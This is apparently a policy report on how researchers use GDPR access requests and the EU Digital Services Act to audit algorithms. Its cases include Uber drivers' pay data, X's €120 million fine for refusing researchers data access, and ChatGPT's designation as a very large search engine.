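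Amsterdam developed its own model to choose which welfare applications to investigate, and it readily released the code and documentation. According to Lighthouse Reports, data protection law prevented the city from sharing records about individual applicants, so the reporters designed tests and the city ran them, returning totals for groups defined by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood. Among applicants who did not need investigating, the original model wrongly flagged 44 per cent of those without Dutch citizenship and 26 per cent of Dutch citizens. The city adjusted the model and tried it on real applications in 2023, but the adjusted version wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often, and the city abandoned it.

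This let the city keep every applicant's file while giving the reporters the error rates they had lacked in Rotterdam. But the work was slow, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. The reporters also had to trust that the totals were genuine, though they saw no sign of tampering. That trust would be harder to justify with an agency as hostile as the Swedish one, unless an independent body such as ISF ran the tests.

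## Uber drivers' use of data protection law to study pay algorithms

Freedom-of-information law doesn't cover a private company such as Uber, but data protection law gives each driver a right to a copy of the data Uber holds about them. Researchers at the University of Oxford combined the data of 258 drivers and found that Uber often kept more of the fare than the 25 per cent it had advertised.

### How an access request works

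Under the GDPR and its British equivalent, an organisation normally has a month to answer a person's request for a copy of their data, or up to three months if the request is complex. The first copy is free. The organisation must also explain why it uses the data and who receives them. If it makes important decisions about the person entirely by computer, it must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The person can have a union or charity send the request for them.

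The organisation can refuse or charge for a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". It can also withhold material if providing a copy would harm someone else's rights, such as a passenger's privacy.

A single driver's records show what he earned, but not whether a bad month was due to the algorithm, his area or luck. If hundreds of drivers send the same data request, they get files with largely the same columns, which researchers can merge and compare. The company still decides what it records, but not which drivers take part or what questions the researchers ask. The files can also include data that a browser extension couldn't copy because the company never shows it on a screen.

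### How the Oxford team got its data

Uber originally based UK fares on the distance and duration of the trip and took a fixed commission of 20 per cent, later 25 per cent. It introduced "dynamic pricing" in London in February 2023 and had extended it to the rest of the country by that summer. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary separately, depending on the place, the time, the likelihood of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose. Uber also removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly statements and banned drivers from asking passengers what they had paid.

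*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examined what had changed. The researchers worked for two years with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data. Drivers signed an affidavit allowing the non-profit to request their data and receive the replies on their behalf. The 258 drivers who volunteered their data had made more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Fifteen drivers also attended a session that helped the researchers decide what to measure.

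Uber typically sent each driver 40 to 45 files. The researchers worked out how to read them with help from Uber's guidance, drivers and union organisers. They carried out a data protection impact assessment, which EU DisinfoLab had failed to do, and obtained ethical approval. A tool for reading individual drivers' files ran on one laptop at Worker Info Exchange, and only a senior staff member could use that laptop. The researchers' own copy of the data contained no names or email addresses and had codes in place of driver IDs.

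### Calculating pay and Uber's share

To calculate hourly pay, the researchers added up all payments to and from a driver in a week and divided the total by the hours worked. Uber counts only the time a driver spends travelling to a pickup or carrying a passenger as working time. An employment tribunal, whose view the UK Supreme Court upheld in 2021, also counted the time a driver is logged in and waiting for a job. From 2020 to 2024 the drivers earned an average of £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition but £15.98 by the tribunal's, before paying for fuel, insurance and maintenance.

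Uber's share was harder to calculate because its replies listed the fares, which it no longer showed drivers, in a different file from the drivers' payments, with no trip number to link the two. The researchers matched fares to payments by timestamp to work out how each fare was split. One driver told them that a passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32, which would make Uber's share 50 per cent.

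The researchers couldn't calculate Uber's share for the year before dynamic pricing, because the column that had shown the passenger's fare apparently showed something else from February 2022 until a year later. They had to compare the new shares with the older fixed commission instead. Any audit that relies on access requests faces this risk, because a company can change what a column means without telling the people who receive the data.

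### What changed after dynamic pricing

After adjusting for inflation, average hourly pay by the tribunal's definition fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. By Uber's definition, it fell from £37.01 to £35.91. The first fall is larger because the tribunal's definition includes waiting time, which Uber does not count or pay for. In most months since 2023, drivers spent longer waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

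Uber has said that its share of fares has been stable for years. The study partly supports this, because Uber's mean share after dynamic pricing began was still 25 per cent. But the median was 29 per cent. Uber took more than half the fare on some trips, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Only 46 per cent of drivers still kept an average of 75 per cent or more.

Uber could earn more without raising its mean share because it took larger shares of expensive fares. If it takes 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £40 fare, its mean share is 25 per cent, but it keeps £17 of the £50, compared with £12.50 under the old 25 per cent commission. Binns and colleagues estimated that the amount Uber kept for each hour a driver was on a trip, before its other costs, rose by 38 per cent, from £8.47 to £11.70. The earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022,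 when the pandemic disrupted travel, so pricing may not explain the whole increase.

Of the 114 drivers with data for every month of the year before and the year after, 21 earned more per hour and 93 earned less. The group's average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The paper calls this a larger drop than the one among all drivers, but that seems true only if these two figures, unlike the earlier ones, are not adjusted for inflation. Drivers whose hourly pay rose tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered, but the researchers found no clear difference in hours or experience.

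The team also tested whether drivers could still use experience to predict their pay. It trained statistical models on one year's trips, using more than 60 details such as distance and time of day, and had them predict pay for the next year's trips. A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. Models trained on 2021 data scored 0.84 for 2022, but those trained on 2022 data scored minus 54 for 2023. Models trained on 2023 data scored 0.89 for 2024, so drivers could perhaps learn the new pattern if Uber did not change it again.

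### The limits of the sample

The 258 drivers are a tiny fraction of Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers. They had all signed up with an organisation that campaigns for gig workers, so they may have been more likely than other drivers to have had problems with Uber. The proportions of men and women were similar to those in the trade as a whole, but the drivers were younger. About 58 per cent were under 40, compared with 32 per cent of London's private hire drivers.

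The researchers also could not show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed over the same period, and drivers in the study complained that Uber had recruited too many new drivers. The findings about Uber's share are more reliable because they come from how Uber split each fare. But Uber subtracts passenger discounts and costs such as London's congestion charge when it calculates its share. The researchers did not subtract discounts, because Uber had chosen to offer them, and they could not match the other costs to individual trips.

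The method also takes a lot of work. Companies often give complete replies only after complaints to regulators or pressure from lawyers, and someone has to store the data safely for years. In January 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €10 million, partly for making data requests unnecessarily complicated for drivers.

### Uber and Ola in the Amsterdam courts

Drivers, mostly from the UK, had already taken Uber and its Indian competitor Ola to court in Amsterdam, with support from Worker Info Exchange and a drivers' union. They wanted fuller copies of their data and an explanation of how the apps allocated work, set pay and detected supposed fraud.

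Uber argued that the drivers were abusing the right of access because they wanted the data for other purposes. The district court rejected this argument in March 2021, holding that drivers could make a request even if they and their union also wanted to clarify their employment status or gather evidence against Uber. But it denied many of their requests, and the drivers appealed.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with the drivers. It ruled that Uber had to explain how it used their data to allocate trips and set fares, and that Ola had to explain, among other things, the fraud scores it gave drivers. Uber said its staff had reviewed its decisions to dismiss several drivers for alleged fraud, but the court found the staff's involvement little more than symbolic and treated the dismissals as automated.

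The companies had argued that explanations would reveal trade secrets and help dishonest drivers avoid detection. The Swedish welfare agency had also made the second argument. The Amsterdam court considered a complete refusal to explain disproportionate, given the effect on drivers of losing their work without knowing why. The companies had to tell drivers the main criteria and how these had affected the decision, but they did not have to publish their code.

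Uber also cited passengers' privacy as a reason to withhold individual ratings. This was reasonable, because a driver who remembers a trip might work out who gave him one star and where that person lives. The district court had addressed this concern by ordering Uber to release the ratings in anonymised form.

Uber did not immediately give the drivers the explanations they had won in court. In October 2023 the district court ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with the ruling in the cases of two dismissed drivers.

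### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet claimed trade secrecy.

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually used to reach its result. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. The firm might, for example, tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. Reporters had tested Rotterdam's welfare model in much the same way.

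A company that withholds information to protect a trade secret or another person's privacy must now show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much of it the applicant can see. National law cannot automatically bar access because a trade secret is involved.

The right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions that have a legal or similarly serious effect on a person, and it covers only that person's case. Drivers could compare their explanations, but an outside researcher with no data in the system has no right to one.

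### The Commission's proposed limit

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 12(5) of the GDPR as part of the omnibus bill on data rules. The change would let a controller refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person "abuses the rights conferred by this regulation for purposes other than the protection of ...".

This could mean that making a request for a purpose other than data protection is itself an abuse, or that the company must also show some misconduct. The examples in the Commission's explanatory text support the second reading, and none of them covers a driver who wants to check her pay. They describe people who try to provoke a refusal so they can claim compensation, who only want to harm the company, or who offer to withdraw a request in return for a benefit.

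Two other parts of the proposal would hinder audits more. Controllers would need only "reasonable grounds to believe" that a request was excessive. The explanatory text also treats "overly broad and undifferentiated requests" as excessive. The Oxford researchers needed broad requests because nobody outside Uber could have known which of some 40 files contained the fares.

The proposal would also depart from case law. In October 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in *FT v DW* (C-307/22) that a dental patient was entitled to a free first copy of his records without giving a reason, even though he wanted them for a possible malpractice claim.

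A June compromise draft by the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, was less restrictive. It dropped the phrase about other purposes and let a controller refuse a request if it could demonstrate "an abusive intention". It also required the controller to prove that a request was excessive and to tell the person why it had refused. But one of its examples of abuse was sending large numbers of nearly identical requests solely to cause harm. Worker Info Exchange sends similar requests for hundreds of drivers, and a company in a pay dispute could try to describe that as a campaign to harm it.

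None of this is law as of December 2026. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, but Parliament had not yet adopted its own, and its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and Parliament is expected to adopt its own in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The wording can still change in the negotiations that follow.

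### Tactical requests and the case against a purpose test

Businesses have a fair complaint about some requests. A man living in Austria signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run German optician, and asked for his data 13 days later. The firm refused, and he sought damages. It argued that he was known for doing this, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court Defines Limits to the GDPR Right of Access*. A small shop has to spend time on each such request, and a mistake can lead to a claim.

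In March 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company may refuse an access request, even a person's first, if it was made solely to claim compensation afterwards (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24*, 2026). But the company needs strong evidence, and the data protection blog datenschutz-notizen expected this threshold to be hard to meet (*When access requests become abusive*). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) advised clients not to use the ruling to refuse requests that are merely difficult.

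Companies would still like a lower threshold, since wrongly refusing a request can make them liable for damages. The Commission justifies one in its proposal on the grounds that a company cannot easily prove what someone else intended. However, the Court has already given companies a defence against the worst requests. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CJEU First Request for Access May Be Rejected as Abusive Under GDPR*, notes that someone who hands over data to manufacture a claim cannot recover damages for the resulting loss of control.

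Opponents say the proposal would affect far more people than serial claimants. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, argues that it would weaken a central tool for uncovering discrimination, profiling and unlawful data use. The privacy organisation noyb (2026) recommends rejecting the change. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the omnibus would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

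A purpose test would affect journalists too. In 2017 the French reporter Judith Duportail asked the dating app Tinder for her data, received about 800 pages and wrote about them in the Guardian. Her article concerned privacy, so she could probably have satisfied even a strict test, but a reporter investigating pay or prices would find that harder.

Mondaq's *Digital Package on Simplification* calls the practical effect speculative, because a request would still have to be manifestly unfounded or excessive. That offers drivers limited reassurance, since the draft treats abuse as one ground for finding a request excessive. A company could also refuse a request and leave the driver to complain to a regulator or sue. Even if most drivers eventually won, an audit that needs hundreds of replies from the same period could fail in the meantime.

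The omnibus would not change British law, so the drivers in the Oxford study would keep their rights, but drivers in the EU might not. Today, if a driver in the EU asks Uber for her data and says she wants to compare her pay with her colleagues', the company cannot refuse for that reason. Under the Commission's wording, that explanation could give Uber grounds to refuse.

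## X and the EU right of access to public platform data

Access requests produce data only about the people who make them, so researchers who want to study a whole social network need another source. Article 40(12) of the DSA gives them a right to data that the largest platforms and search engines display publicly. X rejected most researchers who tried to use it, and later defended itself partly by citing its users' privacy. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the first to find a breach of the DSA, fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failing to give researchers access to public data. The rest was for X's blue "verified" badges and its archive of advertisements.

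### Who qualifies

The Commission designates a platform as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher who wants public data from such a platform applies to the platform itself. National regulators take part only in a separate, stricter procedure for non-public data. The applicant must meet four conditions:

- She is independent of commercial interests.
- She discloses who funds the research.
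- She can keep the data secure and confidential and protect personal data, and describes how she will do it.
- She shows that the data and the period she asks for are necessary for her research and proportionate to it.

She must also use the data only for research that contributes to understanding "systemic risks" in the EU. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate and public security. Article 40(12) does not require her to work for a university, live in the EU or publish her results. A campaign group can therefore qualify for data under the DSA even if it would struggle to count as a research body under the GDPR.

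The DSA does not define "publicly accessible" data. Its preamble gives examples, such as the number of reactions, shares and comments on content from public pages, public groups and public figures. X argued that these examples pointed to aggregate figures, but the European Commission replied that they were only examples and that the right covers whatever is publicly accessible on the platform's interface. It is still hard to say whether the right covers a post that is visible only to people who log in, or a post whose author has 50 followers but which the algorithm shows to thousands of strangers.

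### How X handled applications

Until the spring of 2023, Twitter let thousands of academics collect up to 10 million posts a month free of charge. Under Elon Musk, the company closed that programme and directed researchers to its paid tiers. A basic tier at about $100 allowed only 10,000 posts, one million posts a month cost $5,000, and the tier for large businesses started at $42,000 a month.

The right to public data has applied to X since 28 August 2023, but for the first ten weeks researchers had no real alternative to paying for the data. X later said they could have written to a general email address for questions about the EU. It had not told them that they could request data there, and it admitted that nobody had made such a request.

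X introduced an application form on 9 November 2023 and had three employees review applications part-time. They approved none until 26 January 2024. By 8 May, X had approved 12 applications and rejected 243, an acceptance rate of 4.7 per cent. These figures are public because a US House of Representatives committee released a copy of the decision in January 2026. Most of the other numbers in that copy are redacted, as Marsh and Seiling (2026) point out in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*.

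Many applications may have been incomplete, so a low acceptance rate does not prove that X broke the law. In 123 of the 243 rejections, X said that the applicant would not use the data "solely" for research on systemic risks in the EU. The European Commission concentrated on this reason and did not object to rejections for lack of detail. X took "solely" to mean that every use of the data must directly and exclusively serve research on those risks. On the Commission's reading, the research need only contribute to understanding the risks, though researchers may not use the data for anything other than research, such as training a commercial AI model. A study of election disinformation worldwide can therefore qualify if it helps to explain what happens in the EU.

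The Commission examined four of these rejections in detail. In one case, X's staff had recorded no reason before sending the standard refusal. In another, they thought the project related "only tangentially" to public debate and elections. X objected that the Commission had picked unusually weak examples, which showed a few isolated errors at most. But X also defended its reasoning for these rejections, so it would probably have rejected similar projects.

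X gave successful applicants a standard allowance of one million posts a month, whatever they had asked for, and some needed more. One researcher reported in March 2024 that the allowance was too small and still had no decision in late September. The Commission found that X had broken the law by delaying access to the data researchers needed. After X explained how it extended access periods, the Commission dropped its earlier complaint that X granted access for only six months at a time.

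### X's privacy arguments

X refused two researchers access because their institutions were outside the EU, although both wanted to study risks inside it. One of them had answered X's questions over a four-month period before he learned this. The refusals did not mention data protection, which X raised later in its reply to the Commission's preliminary findings. X argued that favouring EU organisations would ensure that research met EU data protection standards, and said it wanted to reduce the risks of sending personal data abroad.

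The GDPR restricts such transfers but allows them under conditions, such as approved contract clauses. The European Commission answered that X was responsible for making the transfers lawful. X was already selling access to customers outside the EU, so it presumably knew how to do this.

X also warned that a business or a hostile government could pose as a researcher and use the data to manipulate voters. It said even public posts could reveal sensitive information, especially if someone analysed them in bulk or kept posts that users had deleted. X complained that the Commission had not explained how Article 40(12) fits with the GDPR, and said this was why X had been cautious.

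The Commission's best reply was that X sold the same data. Approved researchers received free access to the $5,000 tier, which gave paying customers the same level of detail about the same people. A hostile government could easily afford that tier. X even suggested the paid tiers to applicants in its standard rejection email, which it probably would not have done if it had thought them dangerous. Only a small share of the rejections mentioned privacy or security.

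These facts strongly suggest that privacy was not the reason for most of the refusals, but they do not show that the data is harmless. The Commission did not examine whether X's commercial sales complied with the GDPR, and X would have to restrict any that did not. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) argues that data on sale to anyone with $5,000 a month cannot plausibly be too sensitive for vetted researchers. That is a good argument against refusing access, but the people described in the data still have an interest in how researchers store, combine and publish it.

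On bulk analysis, the Commission noted that a study of systemic risks often has to find the patterns X called sensitive. For example, a study of a coordinated campaign must identify accounts that post the same message at the same time. The Commission thought X should have looked for a safer way to give access before refusing it. It did not separately answer X's point about deleted posts. This was X's strongest point, because someone who deletes a post about her illness probably also wants it removed from researchers' files.

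Data protection law did not require X to turn these researchers away. Article 40(12) obliges X to supply the data to researchers who qualify, and the GDPR allows personal data to be processed to meet a legal obligation. X could reject an applicant who was unable to keep the data safe. If it had found a weakness in an applicant's security plan, it could have named the weakness and refused access until the applicant fixed it.

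### The ban on scraping

X's terms prohibited scraping "in any form, for any purpose" without its written consent. One researcher told the Commission that university ethics boards are reluctant to approve studies that break a platform's terms. The ban could therefore stop a study even if X never sued anyone.

X said that researchers could have asked for permission and that none had. The European Commission replied that X had never advertised a way to ask. The Commission also held that requiring permission was an undue delay, because researchers who meet the conditions already have a right to the data. X therefore had to lift its contractual ban on scraping for these researchers, though it could still use technical checks to find and stop other scrapers.

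X argued more specifically that the EU's legislators could not have meant to allow scraping. Under the DSA's preamble, platforms are to anonymise or pseudonymise personal data unless this would make the research impossible, but scrapers collect names and posts exactly as they appear. The Commission answered that this duty applies when a platform hands data over, and that with scraping the platform only has to refrain from preventing access. This reading is reasonable, but it removes a safeguard. X can replace names with codes before it supplies a dataset, whereas a researcher who scrapes has to do this herself after collecting the names.

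Marsh and Seiling explain that, in practice, a researcher who believes she qualifies can start scraping without asking, but the platform may detect and block her. She would then have to show that she meets the conditions and ask the platform to let her continue. If she turned out not to qualify, she would presumably have been in breach of contract from the start.

The Commission told X to stop prohibiting qualified researchers from collecting public data independently, but it did not mention rules against fake accounts. It said that researchers need to probe recommendation algorithms and observe how they react, which often requires fake accounts. A researcher who creates them cannot be sure that the exemption for scraping also protects her from a legal claim over false identities.

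### The appeal and the action plan

X.AI Holdings, one of the companies that the Commission held liable, has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The court's notice, *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), summarises eight arguments. In one, the company argues that the Commission read Article 40(12) too broadly and invented duties about the scope and manner of access. The notice's summary of this argument does not mention users' privacy. Most of the other arguments concern procedure, the fine, and whether the Commission could hold the wider corporate group and Musk liable. X.AI Holdings could therefore win without a ruling on what Article 40(12) means.

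X has had to draw up a plan to correct the breaches. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised to screen applications better and faster, give access free of charge and change its terms so that they no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data. The Commission accepted the plan on 16 July 2026. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry it out and must then submit an independent audit of the changes.

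The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had given its opinion a month earlier. It considered the proposed changes partly adequate but the audit measures insufficient, so it judged the whole plan insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan after clarifying several points that X must take into account, and said it would monitor the issues the Board had raised.

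The Board had good reason to worry about the audit. Bekavac and Palmieri warn that an auditor could just confirm that X has an application form, charges no fee and has rewritten its terms, without checking whether the data are complete. They add that X changed auditors after it received the only critical report in the first round of DSA audits. X also promised "appropriate volumes of data", a phrase that nobody has defined. Even if its terms no longer forbid scraping, X could still block researchers by technical means.

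### Democracy Reporting International's case in Berlin

The Commission's fine did not give any researcher access to X's data. On 12 December 2025, a week after the decision, X rejected an application for data from Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin-based non-profit. DRI wanted to look for coordinated fake accounts and foreign interference before the Hungarian parliamentary election of April 2026. Five days after the rejection, DRI asked a court for an urgent order.

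Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) describe the case from the winning side in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. They work for DRI and for the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a legal non-profit that supported DRI's case. DRI had lost an earlier case about a German election because it waited too long to sue, so this time it set X strict deadlines.

The main dispute was about where DRI could sue. Under EU rules, a claimant must normally sue a company where it is based, which for X is Ireland. Litigation there is too expensive for most research budgets. In cases of tort (a wrong that does not arise from a contract), a claimant can also sue where the harm occurs. The first court decided it had no jurisdiction, but the Berlin Court of Appeal disagreed on 17 February 2026. It treated X's refusal as comparable to a tort and placed the harm in Berlin, where DRI would carry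 out the research.

The court's idea of harm is rather abstract, because DRI stood to lose the chance to discover a risk to someone else's election. Other German courts can decide differently. Because the case was urgent, the Berlin judges did not refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice, so no ruling on it binds courts across the EU.

X also argued that only individuals could be researchers, and that DRI was an activist organisation with political objectives. The court rejected both arguments. The DSA does not limit the word "researcher" to individuals, and an organisation can have political aims and still do research. The court also held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves, without waiting for the Commission to act.

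The court ordered X to provide the data until 30 June 2026 without a quota. The data included the text of posts, location tags, likes and replies, along with users' profile pictures, self-descriptions and the names of their followers. X had objected to DRI's data protection measures without saying what was wrong with them. According to Alvarado Rincón and colleagues, the court was satisfied that DRI had described who would have access to the data and how it would secure and handle the data. On proportionality, the judges said little about privacy beyond noting that DRI had explained how it would protect personal data.

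This was enough to answer a vague objection, but the data raise harder questions. A list of the accounts that follow an opposition party can reveal people's political opinions, which are special category data. Self-descriptions were among the most sensitive details in the files that EU DisinfoLab's researcher released. If X had made a specific objection, the court might have had to consider whether DRI needed the names of all those followers or could have used codes instead. The order entitles DRI to receive the data from X, but DRI must still comply with the GDPR when it analyses and publishes them.

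It is unclear whether X complied. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues, who wrote less than three weeks after the judgment, do not say whether DRI had received anything. The court had refused to threaten X with a fine in advance, because German procedure does not allow such threats for this type of order. If X did nothing, DRI would have had to start enforcement proceedings with less than two months left before the election.

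### What official research data leave out

Even researchers whom a platform has approved may get a poor picture of what its users see. Bekavac and Palmieri tested this on Instagram and TikTok, whose official research interfaces they consider the most mature. During the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election, they ran test accounts and recorded every post that Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's For You feed sent to these accounts, along with all the accompanying data. They then requested the same posts from the Meta Content Library and the TikTok Research API.

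On Instagram, 49.35 per cent of the posts were unavailable because their authors had too few followers for Meta to treat the posts as public. New content could take up to four days to reach the interfaces, so researchers could not get Stories and live streams that disappeared within a day. On TikTok, between 17.7 and 23.3 per cent of posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken TikTok's rules. The rate was roughly twice as high for political posts. Some of the missing posts had reached millions of views.

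The posts that remained came with less information. TikTok sent 186 data fields to a user's browser but gave researchers only 32. For an Instagram post, researchers got 100 of 236 fields. Some of the missing fields may be uninteresting technical details, so the counts could overstate the loss. But others were moderation labels, labels for AI-generated content and signs that the platform had reduced a post's reach. Researchers need these to find out what the company did with a post, and withholding them does little to protect its author's privacy.

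Meta also limited researchers to 1,000 queries a week, which they could use up on the comments under a handful of viral posts.

The percentages come from test accounts in two election periods, and real users' feeds may differ. The method is still a fair test of the interfaces, because each company had shown these posts to the test accounts and then could not or would not supply them to researchers.

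Privacy can justify some of the gaps. A follower threshold protects people who post for a small circle, although Instagram itself had recommended these posts to strangers. The interfaces should also distinguish posts that users delete from posts that the platform removes, which they apparently do not do. A user who deletes her own post has a good claim that researchers should lose it too. But when the platform removes a post for breaking its rules, researchers may need it to judge whether the platform acted correctly or too late. They could keep such posts in a secure environment without the authors' names.

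Bekavac and Palmieri would define publicly accessible data as everything a platform actively recommends to its users, along with all the data sent to their devices. They would protect privacy by regulating how researchers access the data, without excluding any posts. A platform could not narrow this definition on its own, whereas Meta has changed its definition three times. But researchers could collect a video by a teenager with 60 followers if an algorithm sent it to strangers, even though she did not choose a large audience. Other safeguards would therefore have to replace the follower threshold. For example, a platform could supply posts from small accounts without names or profile pictures.

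### Why researchers need to scrape, and what they owe the people in the data

Bekavac and Palmieri could measure the gaps only because they had scraped the feeds themselves. Researchers who rely on an official interface cannot count the posts it leaves out. NYU's browser extension had provided a similar check on Facebook's archive of political ads. X has admitted that its interface "does not have 100% parity" with what the site shows publicly. The European Commission gave another reason for scraping: X's interface does not let researchers test how a user's actions change the feed the algorithm selects.

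The DSA stops a platform from objecting to scraping on contractual grounds, but a researcher who relies on Article 40(12) still has the same GDPR duties as EU DisinfoLab had. These include an impact assessment if she sorts people by their politics.

Marsh and Seiling stress that a researcher who does not apply to the platform must still be able to meet the same security and confidentiality requirements as one who does. Nobody at the platform will have reviewed her plans, so she should write them down before she starts. Marsh and Seiling point to guidance from several research organisations, including model data-sharing agreements from the European Digital Media Observatory.

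Suppose she wants to know whether X's official interface leaves out extreme posts that the algorithm recommends to new users. She needs the posts in the feed, their labels and the time they appeared, but not the profile pictures or follower lists of the people who wrote them. Her software can replace account names with codes as the posts arrive, except where a politician's or an organisation's identity matters to the study. She can publish totals without quoting ordinary users. Article 40(12) will not cover later use of the posts for a study of dating habits.

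A researcher who handles personal data carelessly could also lose the protection that the DSA gives her against the platform. To qualify under Article 40(12), she must, among other conditions, be able to protect personal data. If she leaves names and political labels in an open folder, she risks a GDPR fine and gives X a reason to argue that its ban on scraping applied to her all along.

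## ChatGPT and the EU procedure for access to internal data

A conversation with ChatGPT is normally visible only to the user and OpenAI, so researchers who want to know how ChatGPT treats real users need OpenAI's internal data. Article 40(4) of the DSA lets approved ("vetted") researchers obtain such data from the largest platforms and search engines. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so OpenAI will have to comply with Article 40(4) from January 2027.

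### What the designation covers

ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to come under these rules, as Schumacher (2026) reported in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function over the six months to March 2026, above the 45 million threshold, according to Search Engine Journal. The company must now assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service and pay for independent audits. It has also announced ads in ChatGPT across Europe and will have to publish an archive of them.

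The DSA has no category for chatbots. It defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and an online platform as one that stores users' content and spreads it to the public. A chatbot that answers one person privately does not fit the platform definition well. ChatGPT searches the web for some answers and writes others from what its model learned in training. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

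It is unclear how far the designation reaches beyond search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare it with Snapchat's designation, which covered the app's social network but not its private messaging. OpenAI could use that precedent to argue that a chat in which ChatGPT never searches the web falls outside the DSA's stricter rules.

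The best argument against this is that Article 34 of the DSA requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service and its "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think ordinary chat could count as one. The Commission has also said that it can investigate the functions behind the service and, "where applicable, any related system", but has not specified what that includes.

The model is harder to exclude, at least when it helps produce a search answer. Its training affects which sources ChatGPT selects and how it summarises them, so OpenAI could hardly assess the risks of search while ignoring the model. But this reasoning covers only the model's role in ChatGPT, so it might not give researchers access to data about the same model when another company builds it into its own product.

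The uncertainty matters because ChatGPT may answer the same question with or without searching the web. When a voter asks which party has the toughest climate policy and ChatGPT searches the web, a researcher has a strong claim to data about the answer. If ChatGPT answers without searching, OpenAI can dispute that claim, even though the voter may not notice the difference. The separate right to publicly accessible data under Article 40(12) helps little, because few ChatGPT conversations are public.

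### From the application to the data

The DSA became fully applicable in February 2024, but researchers could not use Article 40(4) until the European Commission had adopted detailed rules. Those rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), took effect on 29 October 2025.

A researcher applies through an EU online portal and submits a separate application for each company's service. She must belong to a research organisation, which can include a civil society group that does scientific research in support of a public-interest mission, according to *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a guide from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. A journalist without such an affiliation does not qualify. The applicant must also meet the conditions on independence, funding, security and necessity that apply to public data, and promise to publish her results free of charge. Her project must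 help people understand systemic risks in the EU and assess what the company does to reduce them.

Companies have to publish catalogues of their data, but researchers may ask for data that the catalogues leave out. The Regulation's examples include what individual users saw and did, how a service personalised its recommendations, content moderation records, and test results for new features. If the data are available elsewhere, the applicant has to explain why that source is not good enough.

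Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, a national authority that helps enforce the DSA. The applicant can apply to the coordinator in her own country or in the country where the company has its EU base. The coordinator in her own country gives only an initial assessment, and the one in the company's country decides. For OpenAI, the deciding coordinator is Coimisiún na Meán. It has 80 working days (about four months) to decide, but can take longer if it gives reasons.

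If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the company a "reasoned request", a formal demand that sets out which data the researcher will receive, how and for how long. It also publishes a summary on the portal.

The coordinator chooses the method of access after considering the researcher's proposal and the company's suggestions. The company might send files over a secure connection, or the researcher might have to work in a secure environment that she cannot take data out of. In that case, the coordinator must obtain documents showing that the operator logs every visit and provides enough computing power for the project. The company may not restrict standard analysis tools or add its own conditions on the use of personal data, unless the request allows it. These rules would have helped the NYU team, which turned down Facebook's election data partly because it could not run its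 own classifiers on the company's laptops.

The procedure makes results hard to check. Vetted researchers are not allowed to show the data to peer reviewers or to colleagues who are not part of the application. A critic who suspects a mistake would have to apply separately and might wait another four months.

After receiving a reasoned request, the company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it does not have access to the data, or if providing them would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide, and must consider whether the chosen method of access already addresses those vulnerabilities. Under the Regulation, commercial concerns can justify tighter security but not an automatic refusal.

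A company that disagrees with the outcome has five working days to ask for mediation, and the coordinator can decline. The company pays for the mediator. The two sides have 20 working days to appoint the mediator and start, and the mediation can last up to 40 more. If they do not agree, the coordinator's decision stands. An application that went through every stage could take about eight months, even if the coordinator met its deadlines and nobody went to court.

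### Who is responsible for the personal data

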